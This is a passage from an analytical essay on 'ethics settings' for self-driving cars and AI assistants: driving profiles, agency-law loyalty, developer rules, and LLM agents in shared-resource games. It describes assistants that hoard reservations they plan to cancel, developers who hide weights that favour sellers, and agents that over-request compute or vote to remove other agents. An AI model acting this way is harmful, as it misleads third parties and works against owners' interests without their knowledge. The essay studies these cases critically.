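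In towns, most of the danger falls on people without a car. Tesla's Full Self-Driving broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones that a Belgian road-safety group tested around Brussels, and tried to pass cyclists where the law forbids it, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*. Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 30 km/h it stops in 9.1 metres, just short of a child who steps out 10 metres ahead. Driving at 40 km/h would save the owner 30 seconds per kilometre, but the car would hit the child at about 28 km/h.

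The altruism weight that a profile expresses can be worked out in principle. Suppose, using invented figures, that a faster profile saves an owner time worth £180 a year, but adds £30 of risk to her and £250 of risk to everyone else. She gains £150 and they lose £250, so she chooses the faster profile if her altruism weight is below 0.6. If all drivers did the same and all the victims were drivers, each would gain £150 and bear £250 of risk from the others. If some victims were pedestrians, drivers would lose less, and pedestrians would bear extra risk without saving any time. An expected fine of more than £150 a year would make even a selfish owner choose the slower profile. The penalty in the simulation of self-adjusting knobs worked the same way.

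If the risk to others came to only £100, all drivers would be better off with the faster profile, and there would be no dilemma among them. The real figure therefore matters, but public crash counts don't provide it. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes, four of them fatal, involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, more than in any earlier month. That total combines FSD with the simpler Autopilot, and without the miles driven in each profile, we can't tell from it whether the faster ones crash more. Details of individual crashes are also hard to get. After a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man, the company's data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged, but Tesla redacted its filing (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*).

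### Which of the claims the profiles support

Tesla's case best fits the claim that makers widen the range of settings. Tesla offered a setting that let its cars roll through stop signs, removed it in a recall, allowed driving profiles on more roads, and then added Mad Max, a more aggressive profile than Hurry. But it also added Sloth, a more cautious one. Evidence of a race between makers would be that others have felt obliged to match Mad Max, which Tesla's menu alone can't show.

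The claim about selfish defaults has less support. The complaint that Standard is too fast suggests that the maker's idea of a normal speed is higher than some customers want, which is the opposite of giving in to selfish buyers. Tesla may be trying to please the average driver, or it may think that keeping up with traffic is safer than obeying a limit others ignore. A similar issue appears with robotaxis, whose passengers don't own the car and may have no profile to choose. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that on 9 October 2026 the regulator began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones. The evidence so far is three video links and one complaint, with no crashes. If the allegation is right, the speeding is the maker's decision or mistake, because no owner chose the setting.

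The profiles show that some people want Mad Max and some want a slower Standard, which is limited evidence of whether owners choose settings that favour themselves. People who write to Tesla's executives or post test drives are a poor sample of those who use FSD to commute. Tesla could settle much of the question by publishing the miles driven in each profile, the crashes per mile in each, and the share of owners who ever change profile.

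## What owners of AI assistants can adjust, and what loyalty allows

A Tesla owner can choose from a menu of driving profiles, including Hurry and the more aggressive Mad Max. The owner of an AI assistant usually has no such menu. She asks for a table for four on Saturday, and the assistant works out the rest, including how much trouble for other people is acceptable.

When an assistant books, buys, bargains or queues for its owner, somebody loses a few pounds or minutes in each conflict and seldom learns why. People use an assistant largely because it will take their side, which nobody expects a car to do for its passenger against a pedestrian in ordinary traffic.

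### Three tables for Saturday

Suppose sixty groups of friends want to eat out in a small town on the same evening. The restaurants have 120 tables between them, and each group has an assistant that books for it. The assistants try to book in random order. A dinner is worth £30 more to a group than it pays, and it earns the restaurant £40. An assistant can also reserve three tables at different restaurants and cancel two of them an hour beforehand. This lets the group choose at the last minute, which is worth another £6 to it. If a group cancels a table late and nobody else takes it, the restaurant loses £5 in food and staff time.

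All sixty groups get a table if each assistant books only one. If each books three, the first forty groups hold all 120 tables and the other twenty find nothing. Eighty tables come free an hour before dinner, but by then half of those twenty groups have given up and cooked at home.

| Own assistant books | Average value if the others book one | Average value if the others book three |
|---|---|---|
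| One table | £30 | £25 |
| Three tables | £36 | £29 |

The £29 comes from a two-thirds chance of holding three tables, worth £36, and a one-sixth chance of finding a table late, worth £30. Booking three is better in both columns, so selfish owners end up with £29 each instead of £30. The diners lose only £60 between them, while the restaurants lose £750 because they miss ten dinners and prepare for 70 tables that stay empty. Like the pedestrians, the restaurants have no setting of their own, and the diners have only a weak selfish motive to stop a practice that costs the restaurants more than twelve times as much as it costs them.

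The altruism weight needed to prevent hoarding depends on what everyone else is doing. If one assistant holds three tables while the others book one, its owner gains £6 and the restaurants lose £10, so any weight above 0.6 prevents it. If all the others are hoarding, the two extra tables also keep another group from booking. The average harm is then at least £25 against a gain of £4, so a weight of 0.16 is enough. An assistant set at 0.3 would therefore hoard when few others did and stop when hoarding became common, provided it could tell how common hoarding was. Normally it can see only that tables are scarce, which could mean that the town is busy.

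### The owner's goals and everyone else's

Each of these assistants did what its owner wanted, which the economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit call direct alignment. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) defines an AI system as directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whether or not it harms others. A system is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects.

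Their example is Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for longer. He finds out that it also increases political polarisation, and he leaves it running. The system is directly aligned with Mark but socially misaligned. In a variant, the polarisation dismays Mark, so the system has failed him too, because he gave it too narrow a goal. Whether a table-hoarding assistant is malfunctioning also depends on its owner. If she would be embarrassed to learn that it held three tables in her name, it has not served her well.

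Korinek and Balwit observe that under direct alignment, an AI system takes account of other people only as far as its operator cares about them. An owner who sets an altruism weight is telling her assistant how much she cares about others, so the setting is a tool for direct alignment. It leads to social alignment only if owners are generous enough. In theory, a perfectly altruistic operator would achieve social alignment, but Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who misjudges what other people want becomes a dictator.

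A socially aligned assistant can still favor its owner on some errands. Societies let companies take customers from each other, although the loser suffers, because they broadly accept competition within the law. Korinek and Balwit use a partial ordering, in which people agree that option A is better than B and C but have no shared view on whether B is better than C. A system is socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings people generally agree on. Few people would object to an assistant that takes the last free table at a restaurant, but most would probably object to one that holds three tables and cancels two. An assistant that books the moment reservations open at midnight, while people without assistants are asleep, falls somewhere in between. In such cases a society may leave owners free to choose, or it may need to settle the matter politically.

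Society can hold assistants to its settled norms in two ways. It can impose them on the owner and rely on her to pass them on, which works if she follows them and the assistant does what she intends. Neither is certain in the restaurant case, where she may not even know how many tables the assistant holds. Society can also impose norms directly on AI systems, which Korinek and Balwit think is increasingly desirable. They point out that this can make a rule easier to enforce, since bias is easier to establish in an algorithm than it was in individual loan officers.

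They also discuss taxes on harmful activities that are not bad enough to ban, and note that letting the injured party charge a fee has the same effect as taxing the harm and giving that party the revenue. A late-cancellation fee works this way. In the example, a fee above £3 a table would make three bookings a bad deal even for a selfish owner, whatever the other groups did. A family that cancelled because a child was ill would also have to pay it.

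### The case for loyalty

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as company directors and lawyers. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt applies it to software, drawing mainly on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law. Under the Restatement, an agent has a fiduciary duty to the person they act for, called the principal. This means the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of their own in everything connected with the job. The agent may not profit personally from the principal's transactions, support the other side in them, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes.

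The duty of loyalty exists because the principal is in a weak position. She hands over a task because she lacks the time or skill for it, so she cannot easily check the work. Writing instructions that cover every case would take up the time she hoped to save, so the duty requires the agent to act in her interest where the instructions leave gaps. Kolt found only limited evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but he notes that profit-seeking companies build them. An agent might use what it learns about its user for personalised marketing, or to train new models she never asked for.

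Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, puts the duty of loyalty on the developer. The developer can change an assistant's behaviour at any time, while the user cannot inspect how it works and relies on it more as she tells it more about herself. Lange argues that this relationship becomes fiduciary when the developer undertakes to act for the user, which it can do through design alone. A company that builds an assistant to present itself as attentive to the user's interests invites her to rely on it, whatever the terms of service disclaim. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant easily crosses this threshold once someone has used it for months, given it custom instructions and trusted it with personal information. The developer then owes her loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and can breach these duties without harming her.

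Loyalty is also largely missing from current engineering practice, according to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026). Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, want developers to add it to value alignment, the training that shapes how a model behaves. They use agency law as a list of harms and look for engineering that avoids them, but they don't want the law to treat software as if it were a human employee. One of their tools is the API, the interface through which one program requests a service from another. If a booking service's API accepted only one reservation per diner per evening, the hoarding would end whatever the altruism weight, as long as diners could not pose as several people or spread their bookings across services.

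### Hidden generosity and open selfishness

Suppose an assistant is buying a second-hand bicycle for its owner, who values the bicycle at £180. The seller has asked for £160 but would accept as little as £120. The assistant can pay £160 or insist on £130, with a 60% chance that the seller agrees and a 40% chance that the deal falls through.

| Assistant's choice | Owner's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
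|---|---|---|---|
| Pay £160 | £20 | £40 | £60 |
| Insist on £130 | £30 | £6 | £36 |

A selfish assistant insists on £130. An assistant with an altruism weight of one half gives paying a score of £40 and insisting a score of £33, so it pays. At a weight of 1, the assistant would be indifferent between any two prices at which the deal was sure to go through, so its owner would in effect have no one bargaining for her.

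If the owner chose the weight of one half, she has been generous with £10 of her own money. But if the developer chose it without telling her, her assistant has sided with the seller in her own purchase, which is close to one of the things the *Restatement* forbids. She is unlikely to find out, because she sees only a bicycle bought at the asking price. A developer that earned a commission from sellers could also use a hidden weight to favour them and describe the same soft bargaining as fairness.

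An assistant that ignores everybody but its owner has drawbacks too. In the bicycle example, it reduces the total value by £24 on average. Kolt wants agents to have a duty of loyalty but thinks loyalty to a single user is too narrow a goal. An agent told to run an online shop might discriminate unfairly between customers on price, or buy products that do great environmental damage. He wants agents to promote a wider set of interests but leaves open how to rank them. One of his unsolved cases is a sale in which the same company's agents act for both the buyer and the seller.

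The two sides are easier to reconcile if we separate the people an assistant deals with from the people it merely affects. The bicycle seller can refuse the price, and he may have an assistant of his own. The groups that could not find a table never agreed to anything, and the restaurants accepted the bookings believing that someone meant to come. Korinek and Balwit count an effect as an externality only when the affected person neither agreed to it nor was compensated. An assistant that followed this test could bargain hard over the bicycle but would hold only one table. The distinction is less clear when a seller is desperate or doesn't know what the bicycle is worth, because his agreement then means less.

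Telling the owner that an assistant gives weight to other people's interests also matters more than how much weight it gives them. If a developer announces that its assistant will never reserve more than one restaurant table for the same evening, an owner may find the rule annoying, but the developer has not deceived her. She can switch to a different assistant, so competition between makers, which might favour selfish cars, could favour selfish assistants too.

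### Where loyalty already stops

Under agency law, an agent has to follow only the principal's lawful instructions. Kolt also cites a leading English treatise, according to which an agent is expected to deal honestly with third parties as well as with the principal. The agent must interpret instructions reasonably, so as to do what the principal would want, and the principal may well not want a reputation for failing to turn up. When an agent acts for several people, the law sometimes requires the agent to be impartial between them, as it does a trustee with several beneficiaries.

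Kolt adds, from the legal literature on delegation, that agents increase the risk to the public by allowing their principals to do more and by sometimes doing things the principals would not have done themselves. The restaurant example involves both. Few people would call three restaurants for one dinner and then call two of them back to cancel, if only because of the effort. Software removes that effort, which had discouraged the practice without any written rule.

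Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) propose in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* that oversight start from the rule that an agent should not do anything that would be illegal for its user. They concede that the law is sometimes ambiguous or does not cover a case, and they want developers to align agents with societal norms and users' well-being as well as with what users and developers intend. Holding three tables probably breaks no law, so this rule would not prevent it.

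A rule requiring honesty is more effective. Booking a table implies that the group means to come, so an assistant that plans from the outset to cancel two bookings out of three misleads at least two restaurants unless it tells them that the bookings are provisional. In the bicycle sale, the rule would stop the assistant from inventing a rival offer, but it could still keep quiet about the £180 its owner would pay. With an altruism weight, a large enough gain for the owner can justify any harm to the seller, whereas a rule against lying applies whether the lie would earn the owner £5 or £5,000.

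### What owners can change today

The developers' own published rules are the best evidence of what an owner may adjust. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models and from users, and that the model should follow the instruction with higher authority when they conflict. A user who asks for help with a bomb therefore cannot override the safety rule against it. OpenAI also expects a model working as an agent to fill in the details of a vague instruction while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. A request for a table on Saturday is a vague instruction, and the two spare reservations are a side effect.

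Anthropic's rules for its Claude models deal more directly with outsiders. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should merely take into account, such as the other side in a negotiation. Claude should be "honest and considerate" towards the other side without representing their interests. This implies that a stranger's interests count for something and an owner's for more, but the document gives no figure, and Claude has to judge each case.

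Askell and colleagues say that Anthropic sets the outer bounds on Claude's behaviour, companies that build products on Claude can change its defaults within those bounds, and users can adjust it further as far as those companies allow. They also want Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". This is much the same boundary as in Thoma's test for paternalism, and a restaurant's empty table seems to fall outside it.

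Claude should also be warier of requests to loosen its default behaviour than of requests to tighten it. For example, Claude can simply follow a request to stop swearing that supposedly comes from the company running the product, because it would do so for any user. Applied to the treatment of strangers, this rule would let an owner make her assistant more generous than usual just by asking, while an owner who wanted it to be more ruthless would meet resistance. Nyholm similarly proposes general boundaries for cars, with room for extra altruism.

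Neither company's rules include an explicit altruism setting, whether a number or a named mode, that fixes how much other people's interests count. The controls that OpenAI has described for its dots, such as approving a purchase or a refund request, are permissions. An approval step at payment would not catch the hoarding of free reservations, which involve no payment.

Owners can still influence how an assistant treats strangers by giving it instructions in ordinary language. "Never hold more than one table" is a precise ethics setting for one kind of errand. "Be considerate" covers every errand, but the owner can't tell whether it means a weight of 0.1 or 0.8. Askell and colleagues prefer judgement to strict rules for most purposes because it adapts to new situations, and they accept that it makes behaviour less predictable. They warn that training is imperfect, so Claude may not always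 behave as they describe.

### When the assistant's picture of its owner is out of date

Many owners will never write such an instruction, and their assistants will infer what they want from the owners' past behavior. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated what this could do to a society whose norms are changing.

Their simulation has 1,000 users, each with an assistant. Each user's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space, with 40 dimensions for society as a whole and 20 for the user's own community. Another point represents the values that best suit current conditions, and it drifts slowly or sometimes jumps. At every step, four things move a user's values: random exploration, the average values of the people she knows, experience of what currently works, and her assistant. The assistant keeps a running average of her past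 values and pulls her back towards it.

For a single user and a steady drift, Tomašev and colleagues derive how far she trails behind the best-suited values:

lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

Here v is the speed of the drift, w is how quickly the user learns from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of her. With the standard values of v = 0.002 and w = 0.05, a user without an assistant lags by 0.04. An assistant with α and λ both at 0.1 doubles her lag to 0.08, and raising α to 0.5 increases it to 0.24, six times the lag without an assistant. If the assistant also updates faster, with λ at 0.5, the lag falls back to 0.08.

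The user would have trouble noticing any of this. The distance between her values and the assistant's estimate of them settles at v/λ, or 0.02 with the standard values, however strong the pull. She keeps using the assistant because it still fits her well, even as both of them fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They also simulated a sudden large change in norms in two populations over 150 steps. Users whose assistants pulled weakly (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those whose assistants pulled strongly (α = 0.5) remained badly adapted and kept using them.

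The lag follows from the assumption that assistants draw people towards their past values, so the simulation can't show how strong that pull is in real life. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with language models changed people's opinions, but changing someone's view is different from holding her to an old one. The model also treats one set of values as best suited to the times, so it counts someone who resists a bad new norm as badly adapted, although Tomašev and colleagues accept that such resistance is sometimes morally necessary. The parameter α measures the assistant's influence over its owner, not how much weight strangers get, so a stronger pull doesn't in itself make anyone more selfish.

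An assistant that learns from its owner's past behavior slows change in either direction. If people in the restaurant town came to frown on holding spare tables, assistants that had learned from years of hoarding would keep drawing their owners back to it. If the town had started out considerate and people were becoming ruder, the same assistants would slow the decline. An owner who wants her assistant to keep up could tell it to ask her every so often how it should treat other people, instead of relying on what she used to do.

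## What happens when agents with different settings share a resource

An owner who tells her assistant to "be considerate" is in effect adjusting an ethics setting without specifying how considerate the assistant should be. Researchers have begun to test such instructions on groups of language models that share points, fish or computing power. Designers of an altruism setting would want to know whether it works as labeled and whether a group always does better when its members raise it.

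The agents in these experiments had no real owners who chose their settings, lost money because of them or changed them after a bad result. The experiments therefore provide no evidence of which settings people would choose. They come closer to testing how the settings affect an agent's behavior. Most of the models are also older or smaller than the best ones available in late 2026.

### One sentence in the instructions

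In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, a player receives 10 points and puts any number of them into a common pot, which grows by 60% before the two players split it equally. Each point contributed therefore gives each player 0.8 points. If both put in everything, each ends with 16 points, and if neither puts in anything, each keeps 10. If one puts in everything and the other puts in nothing, the contributor ends with 8 and the other with 18, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, an agent should contribute everything if its altruism weight (the value it places on the other player's points relative to its own) is above one-quarter, and nothing if it is below.

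The altruistic instructions included the sentence "Prioritize collective welfare", the selfish ones included "Prioritize maximizing your self-payoff", and the neutral ones gave only the rules. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, with 100 games for each of the nine combinations of instructions. Long and Teplica then repeated the games but told each model, falsely, that it was playing against itself. The table shows the resulting change in points contributed per round.

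| Model | Both players altruistic | Both players selfish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 |

The opponent's name led altruistic agents to give less and selfish ones to give more, which suggests that the sentence had not fixed an altruism weight. For Qwen3, the difference between the two settings shrank by about 5.5 points out of 10. This could matter in practice because two copies of a popular assistant will often be on opposite sides of a deal.

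Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models every round whom they were playing, and no longer asked for their reasons. All eight changes in the table fell below 0.7 points, and several reversed direction. Because they made the three revisions together, it isn't clear which of them mattered. An owner would hardly expect any of these revisions to affect what "collective welfare" means.

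Settings with different labels may produce nearly the same behavior. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), two language models wrote aggressive, neutral and cooperative strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The neutral and cooperative strategies behaved alike, cooperating with their own kind in almost every round, so an owner who switched from neutral to cooperative would have changed almost nothing. Only the aggressive strategies differed, usually by defecting in the first round.

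### Where the dial starts

Models also differ before anyone adjusts them. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) placed 225 agents in nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 each. Residents are happiest when their neighbourhood is half full, and they prefer one slightly more than half full to one equally far below half. The researchers told every agent to consider both its own satisfaction and the group's total.

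Suppose an agent moves from a neighbourhood of 20 people to one of 30. Its own satisfaction rises from 0.80 to 0.88, but its old and new neighbours lose a combined 1.36. Only an agent with an altruism weight below about 0.06 would make this move. Yet more than half of the moves by OpenAI's o3-mini lowered total satisfaction without making the mover worse off, and its society ended with 86% of the highest possible satisfaction. The societies of Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models reached 100%.

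All of these agents had the same instructions, so a developer who replaces the model behind an assistant may change how it treats strangers even if the owner's instructions stay the same. A public message board, where agents could post and "like" suggestions, raised o1-mini's result from 86% to 93% but had almost no effect on o3-mini's.

### A vote on who leaves the lake

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a game in which altruism can get an agent eliminated. Five agents share a lake for 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish a round to survive. The fish they leave in the lake double, up to its capacity. Agents can also propose laws, written as short computer programs, and vote on them.

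To find out what changes a vote, Rehm gave eight models a fixed ballot on a law that would permanently remove one agent, either the voter or another. In the harshest version, the lake could provide at most 364 fish over the whole game. Five agents needed 420 fish to survive and four needed 336, so the others could survive only if one was removed.

Some ballots began with a note appealing to duty or self-interest. The duty note described cooperation, including the willingness to remove a fellow agent, as a virtue and promised that sacrifice would "be rewarded at the end of the game through communal survival". The self-interest note included the line "Prioritize your own survival above any collective claim about the greater good."

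| Note | Votes to remove another agent | Votes to remove oneself | Votes to remove oneself in the harshest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% | 34% |
| Duty | 56% | 51% | 91% |
| Self-interest | 63% | 1% | 2.5% |

The first two columns of votes are averages over three levels of scarcity. Both notes had roughly the effects their labels suggest. An impartial agent would give up its place to save four others but keep it when the lake could feed everyone. The duty note changed almost nothing when fish were plentiful. A selfish agent would vote to remove others but not itself.

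However, the duty note endorsed removal outright and promised a reward, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what such framing can do. Averaged over scarcity levels, the note raised votes for self-removal by 17 percentage points in Qwen 3.5 Flash but by 67 points in Mistral Large 3.

Details unrelated to the agents' values also affected their votes. In another test without any note, only 8% of votes favoured a law when the ballot named an agent who would be removed immediately. When the same law would remove someone only if the stock fell later, and the ballot named nobody, 55% favoured it. Most voters in the second group mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it. These agents treated a named victim differently from an unnamed one, a distinction that an altruism weight does not make.

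The ballots did not measure whether the group survived, but Rehm also ran the full game without the notes. When fish were plentiful, the group lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving in 52.5% of runs without the power to make laws and 75% of runs with it. In the harshest version, that power raised the share only from zero to 2.5%, or one run in 40. Agents in that version proposed 118 laws to remove named members immediately, and passed two.

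Giving the group a starting reserve of 100 units raised the success rate in the harshest version to 27.5%, and all five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs. The agents still had to pass laws to share out the reserve, but hardly any of them proposed removing a member. Relieving a shortage, where possible, may help a group more than making its members more willing to sacrifice themselves.

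### A number inside the model

Models can interpret written instructions in different ways. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, instead changed a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it produces an answer. They had Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, answer 50 moral dilemmas after altruistic prompts and again after selfish ones. They used the average difference between the two sets of activations as a direction for altruism, then added β times that direction to the activations while the model played games. This is the closest of these experiments to a literal knob, since raising β should make the model more altruistic and a negative β less so.

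When the model had $100 to divide with someone who had no say, it gave away $15 on average at β = 0 and $55 at β = 3. Raising β made the model give more, but β isn't the weight the model puts on the other player's money. If a dollar is worth the same to both players, an agent would give nothing at any weight below 1 and everything at any weight above 1. An agent that gives $15 or $55 must also be responding to something else, such as a preference for even splits.

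Lowering β to −2 made the model slightly more selfish, but its offers rose again when β went lower. Sun and Zhang suspect that the model may not represent altruism and selfishness as opposite ends of a single scale. When β was above 3 or below −3, the model's answers became less coherent, and some switched between English and Chinese.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports better control. It derived its direction for adjusting the model from the money-dividing game alone, then applied it to other games. In the trust game, where a player sends money that may or may not come back, the model invested 16.4% of its money without adjustment, 43.2% with the setting turned up and 2.8% with it turned down. Contributions to a public good also changed as intended. A setting can carry over to games it was not made for, and turning it down can work, at least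 with that method.

Trusting someone with money also depends on what you expect them to do. Sun and Zhang found that a model's own generosity and its expectations of others were partly separate directions, so they could adjust one while changing the other less. Two agents with the same altruism setting might therefore treat a stranger differently if one expects to be cheated.

Sun and Zhang also found that the model's wording poorly predicted its choices. In a game about compensating someone for a $100 loss, raising β from 0 to 5 tripled another model's altruism rating of the answers, but the money offered rose by only 50%. When they built a similar direction for forgiveness, the answers in some games sounded more forgiving while the choices became less so. A company that tested its dial by reading the assistant's explanations would overestimate the dial's effect on the assistant's choices.

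### When everybody serves the group

In the fishing families' problem, a higher altruism weight could only help, because each family just had to leave its second boat ashore. With other shared resources, people need to do different things, and the effect of a higher weight is less simple.

In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave four agents 100 units of computing capacity to share. Each agent saw the capacity needs and values of all four tasks, then made one request. If the requests totalled more than 100, each agent got a proportional share. One version of the instructions was to maximise the payoff of the agent's own principal, and the other was to maximise total welfare. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

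With no limit on requests, GPT-4.1 Mini agents did worse when given the altruistic goal of total welfare. The group's average efficiency fell from 0.997 with the selfish goal to 0.825 with the altruistic one, and a measure of over-requesting rose from 0 to 0.64. This may be because some agents concluded, in their written reasoning, that serving the whole system justified requesting what the whole system needed, not just what their own task needed.

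Suppose the four tasks need 40, 30, 20 and 10 units. If every agent asks for what its task needs, all four get it. If every agent asks for 100 on behalf of the group, each receives 25. The two larger tasks are short by 15 and 5 units, while the two smaller ones have 20 units they can't use. If only the agent with the smallest task asks for 100, it receives about 53 units and wastes 43 of them.

All four agents were trying to get the best total, but they failed because each tried to meet the others' needs instead of leaving the others to meet their own. Two impartial cars have the same problem when both give up the motorway. The remedy here was a rule about requests, and a cap of 30 units per agent helped considerably.

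| Rule, with agents serving total welfare | Efficiency of GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|
| No cap | 0.825 |
| Cap of 30, number visible | 0.903 |
| Visible cap, plus an instruction to ask only for what the task needs | 0.930 |
| Cap of 30, number hidden | 0.958 |
| A price for congestion | 0.968 |

The 30-unit cap worked better when the agents didn't know what it was. Across the models, agents that needed less than 30 units sometimes asked for exactly 30 once they could see the cap. These requests rose from 2 to 16 out of 256 with the altruistic goal, and from 0 to 7 with the selfish goal. Telling the agents to ask only for what the task needed reduced both counts to zero.

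The over-requesting result deserves caution because Abdullah X noticed it after the main analysis, and it concerns only one of the four models in 24 scenarios. The selfish agents may also have looked good because they were not very shrewd. When tasks need more than 100 units in total, a shrewd selfish agent would exaggerate its need to get a larger share, but GPT-4.1 Mini didn't.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, found a different problem with agents that learn by trial and error and do not use language. In their game Cleanup, two agents earn points for picking apples but none for cleaning a polluted river, and the apples grow only if one of them leaves the orchard to clean it.

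| Goal | Points per step, both agents together | Equality of points (0 = one agent has them all, 1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|
| Own points only | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Total points | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Both agents' points, with a preference for equality | 0.31 | 0.77 |

Agents that pursued the group's total reward (an altruism weight of 1) earned 50% more than selfish ones. But in all ten runs, one agent did the cleaning and the other picked nearly all the apples. If these agents had owners, the cleaner's owner would have received almost nothing and would have had a reason to choose a more selfish setting.

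The best agents counted the other's points a little over twice as much as their own and also had a second setting for equality. In nine of ten runs, both agents cleaned. When Wei and colleagues raised the altruism weight much further, the agents again shared both work and points very unequally. An altruism weight alone doesn't account for this inequality, because a total is the same however the agents divide it.

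In their other game, Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them on the trees. More altruism steadily reduced the damage there, as it would have on the families' lake. Every agent can hold back at once, while cleaning a river requires the agents to divide the work.

### A generous minority

When owners choose their own settings, agents with different settings will end up in the same group. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of ten agents in which zero, one or two always gave everything they had to a common pot. The rest ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In each of ten rounds, the pot was tripled and divided equally, so an agent got back only 0.3 tokens for each token it gave.

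Without the generous agents, the others first contributed about 55% of their wealth, and in the baseline condition this share fell by roughly 3 percentage points a round. One generous agent stopped the decline, and with two, contributions rose slightly over time.

The other agents still took advantage of the generous ones. Hu and colleagues asked each agent to predict what the rest would contribute, then compared that prediction with what the agent gave. When a group had two generous agents, the others gave about 4 points less relative to their own predictions than they did when it had none. After ten rounds, the agents played once with nine strangers, and agents from groups with generous members were on the whole no more generous than the rest. The exception was GPT-4.1, which stayed more cooperative if it had played with two generous agents and everyone's contributions had been public.

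Hu and colleagues left the generous agents out of their analysis, so they did not report how much an owner would have given up by using one. Suppose all ten agents hold 10 tokens and would normally contribute half, which leaves each with 20 after the round. If two of them contribute everything and the others don't react, the generous two end up with 18 and the others with 23. The generous agents break even only if the other eight raise their contributions from 50% to about 58%. An owner might accept a generous setting if she expected her agent's example to spread, but she would end up with more if someone else's agent set the example.

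An agent that keeps giving no matter what others do is also easier to exploit. In Long and Teplica's reworded games, GPT-4o's contributions stayed steady or rose when its instructions were altruistic or neutral, regardless of how Claude Sonnet 4 played. If one player gives all 10 points every round and the other gives none, the giver finishes 20 rounds with 160 points and the other player with 360. Chassang's simple altruists lost ground to selfish farms for the same reason.

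Members who pay more than their fair share can protect a group from a few selfish ones. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game that Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran with people, in which six players must jointly pay 120 units or risk losing their savings. When players each pay exactly the fair share of 2 units a round, a single player skipping the last round leaves the group at 118. Groups that paid exactly the fair share often failed this way, while groups that overpaid could absorb the shortfall.

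If one of the six players never contributes, the other five must each contribute 24 units instead of 20 to reach the target of 120. That leaves them with 16 of their 40 units, while the free rider keeps all 40. But if all six contribute 24, the 24 units above the target are wasted. The best altruism setting for an owner's agent therefore depends on the settings of the other five, which the owner usually doesn't know.

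A generous minority also needs time to influence others, since the agents in Hu and colleagues' groups changed their behaviour over several rounds. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) includes a shared resource, such as a forest, that is permanently destroyed if every agent over-extracts in a single round. If that happens in the first round, a good example set in the second would come too late.

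## A mandatory setting, a limited choice, or no setting

When GPT-4.1 Mini agents shared computing capacity, a cap on requests helped more than an instruction to serve the whole group. Governments could similarly regulate cars from outside by prescribing one ethics setting for every car, forbidding settings that favor one person's life over another's, or letting owners choose within limits. Gogoll and Müller want a prescribed setting because they expect owners who choose freely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma.

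### One answer for everybody

Bracanović argues that a mandatory setting suspends people's capacity to make moral decisions when lives depend on it. He also doubts that a rule the state prescribes and enforces should be called an "ethics setting".

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had a similar worry. Its fourteen members, appointed by the transport minister, included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. In one of their examples, a car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff or risk killing the children. A programmer who makes this choice in advance may well pick the answer most people think correct, but is still choosing for somebody else. The commission saw a danger that the state would act "in a very paternalistic manner" by prescribing such answers.

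As in Millar's tunnel case, a rule that protects the children isn't paternalistic towards the driver. She can still complain that someone else decides whether she lives, but a personal ethics setting would put the children in the same position, because she would decide whether they live.

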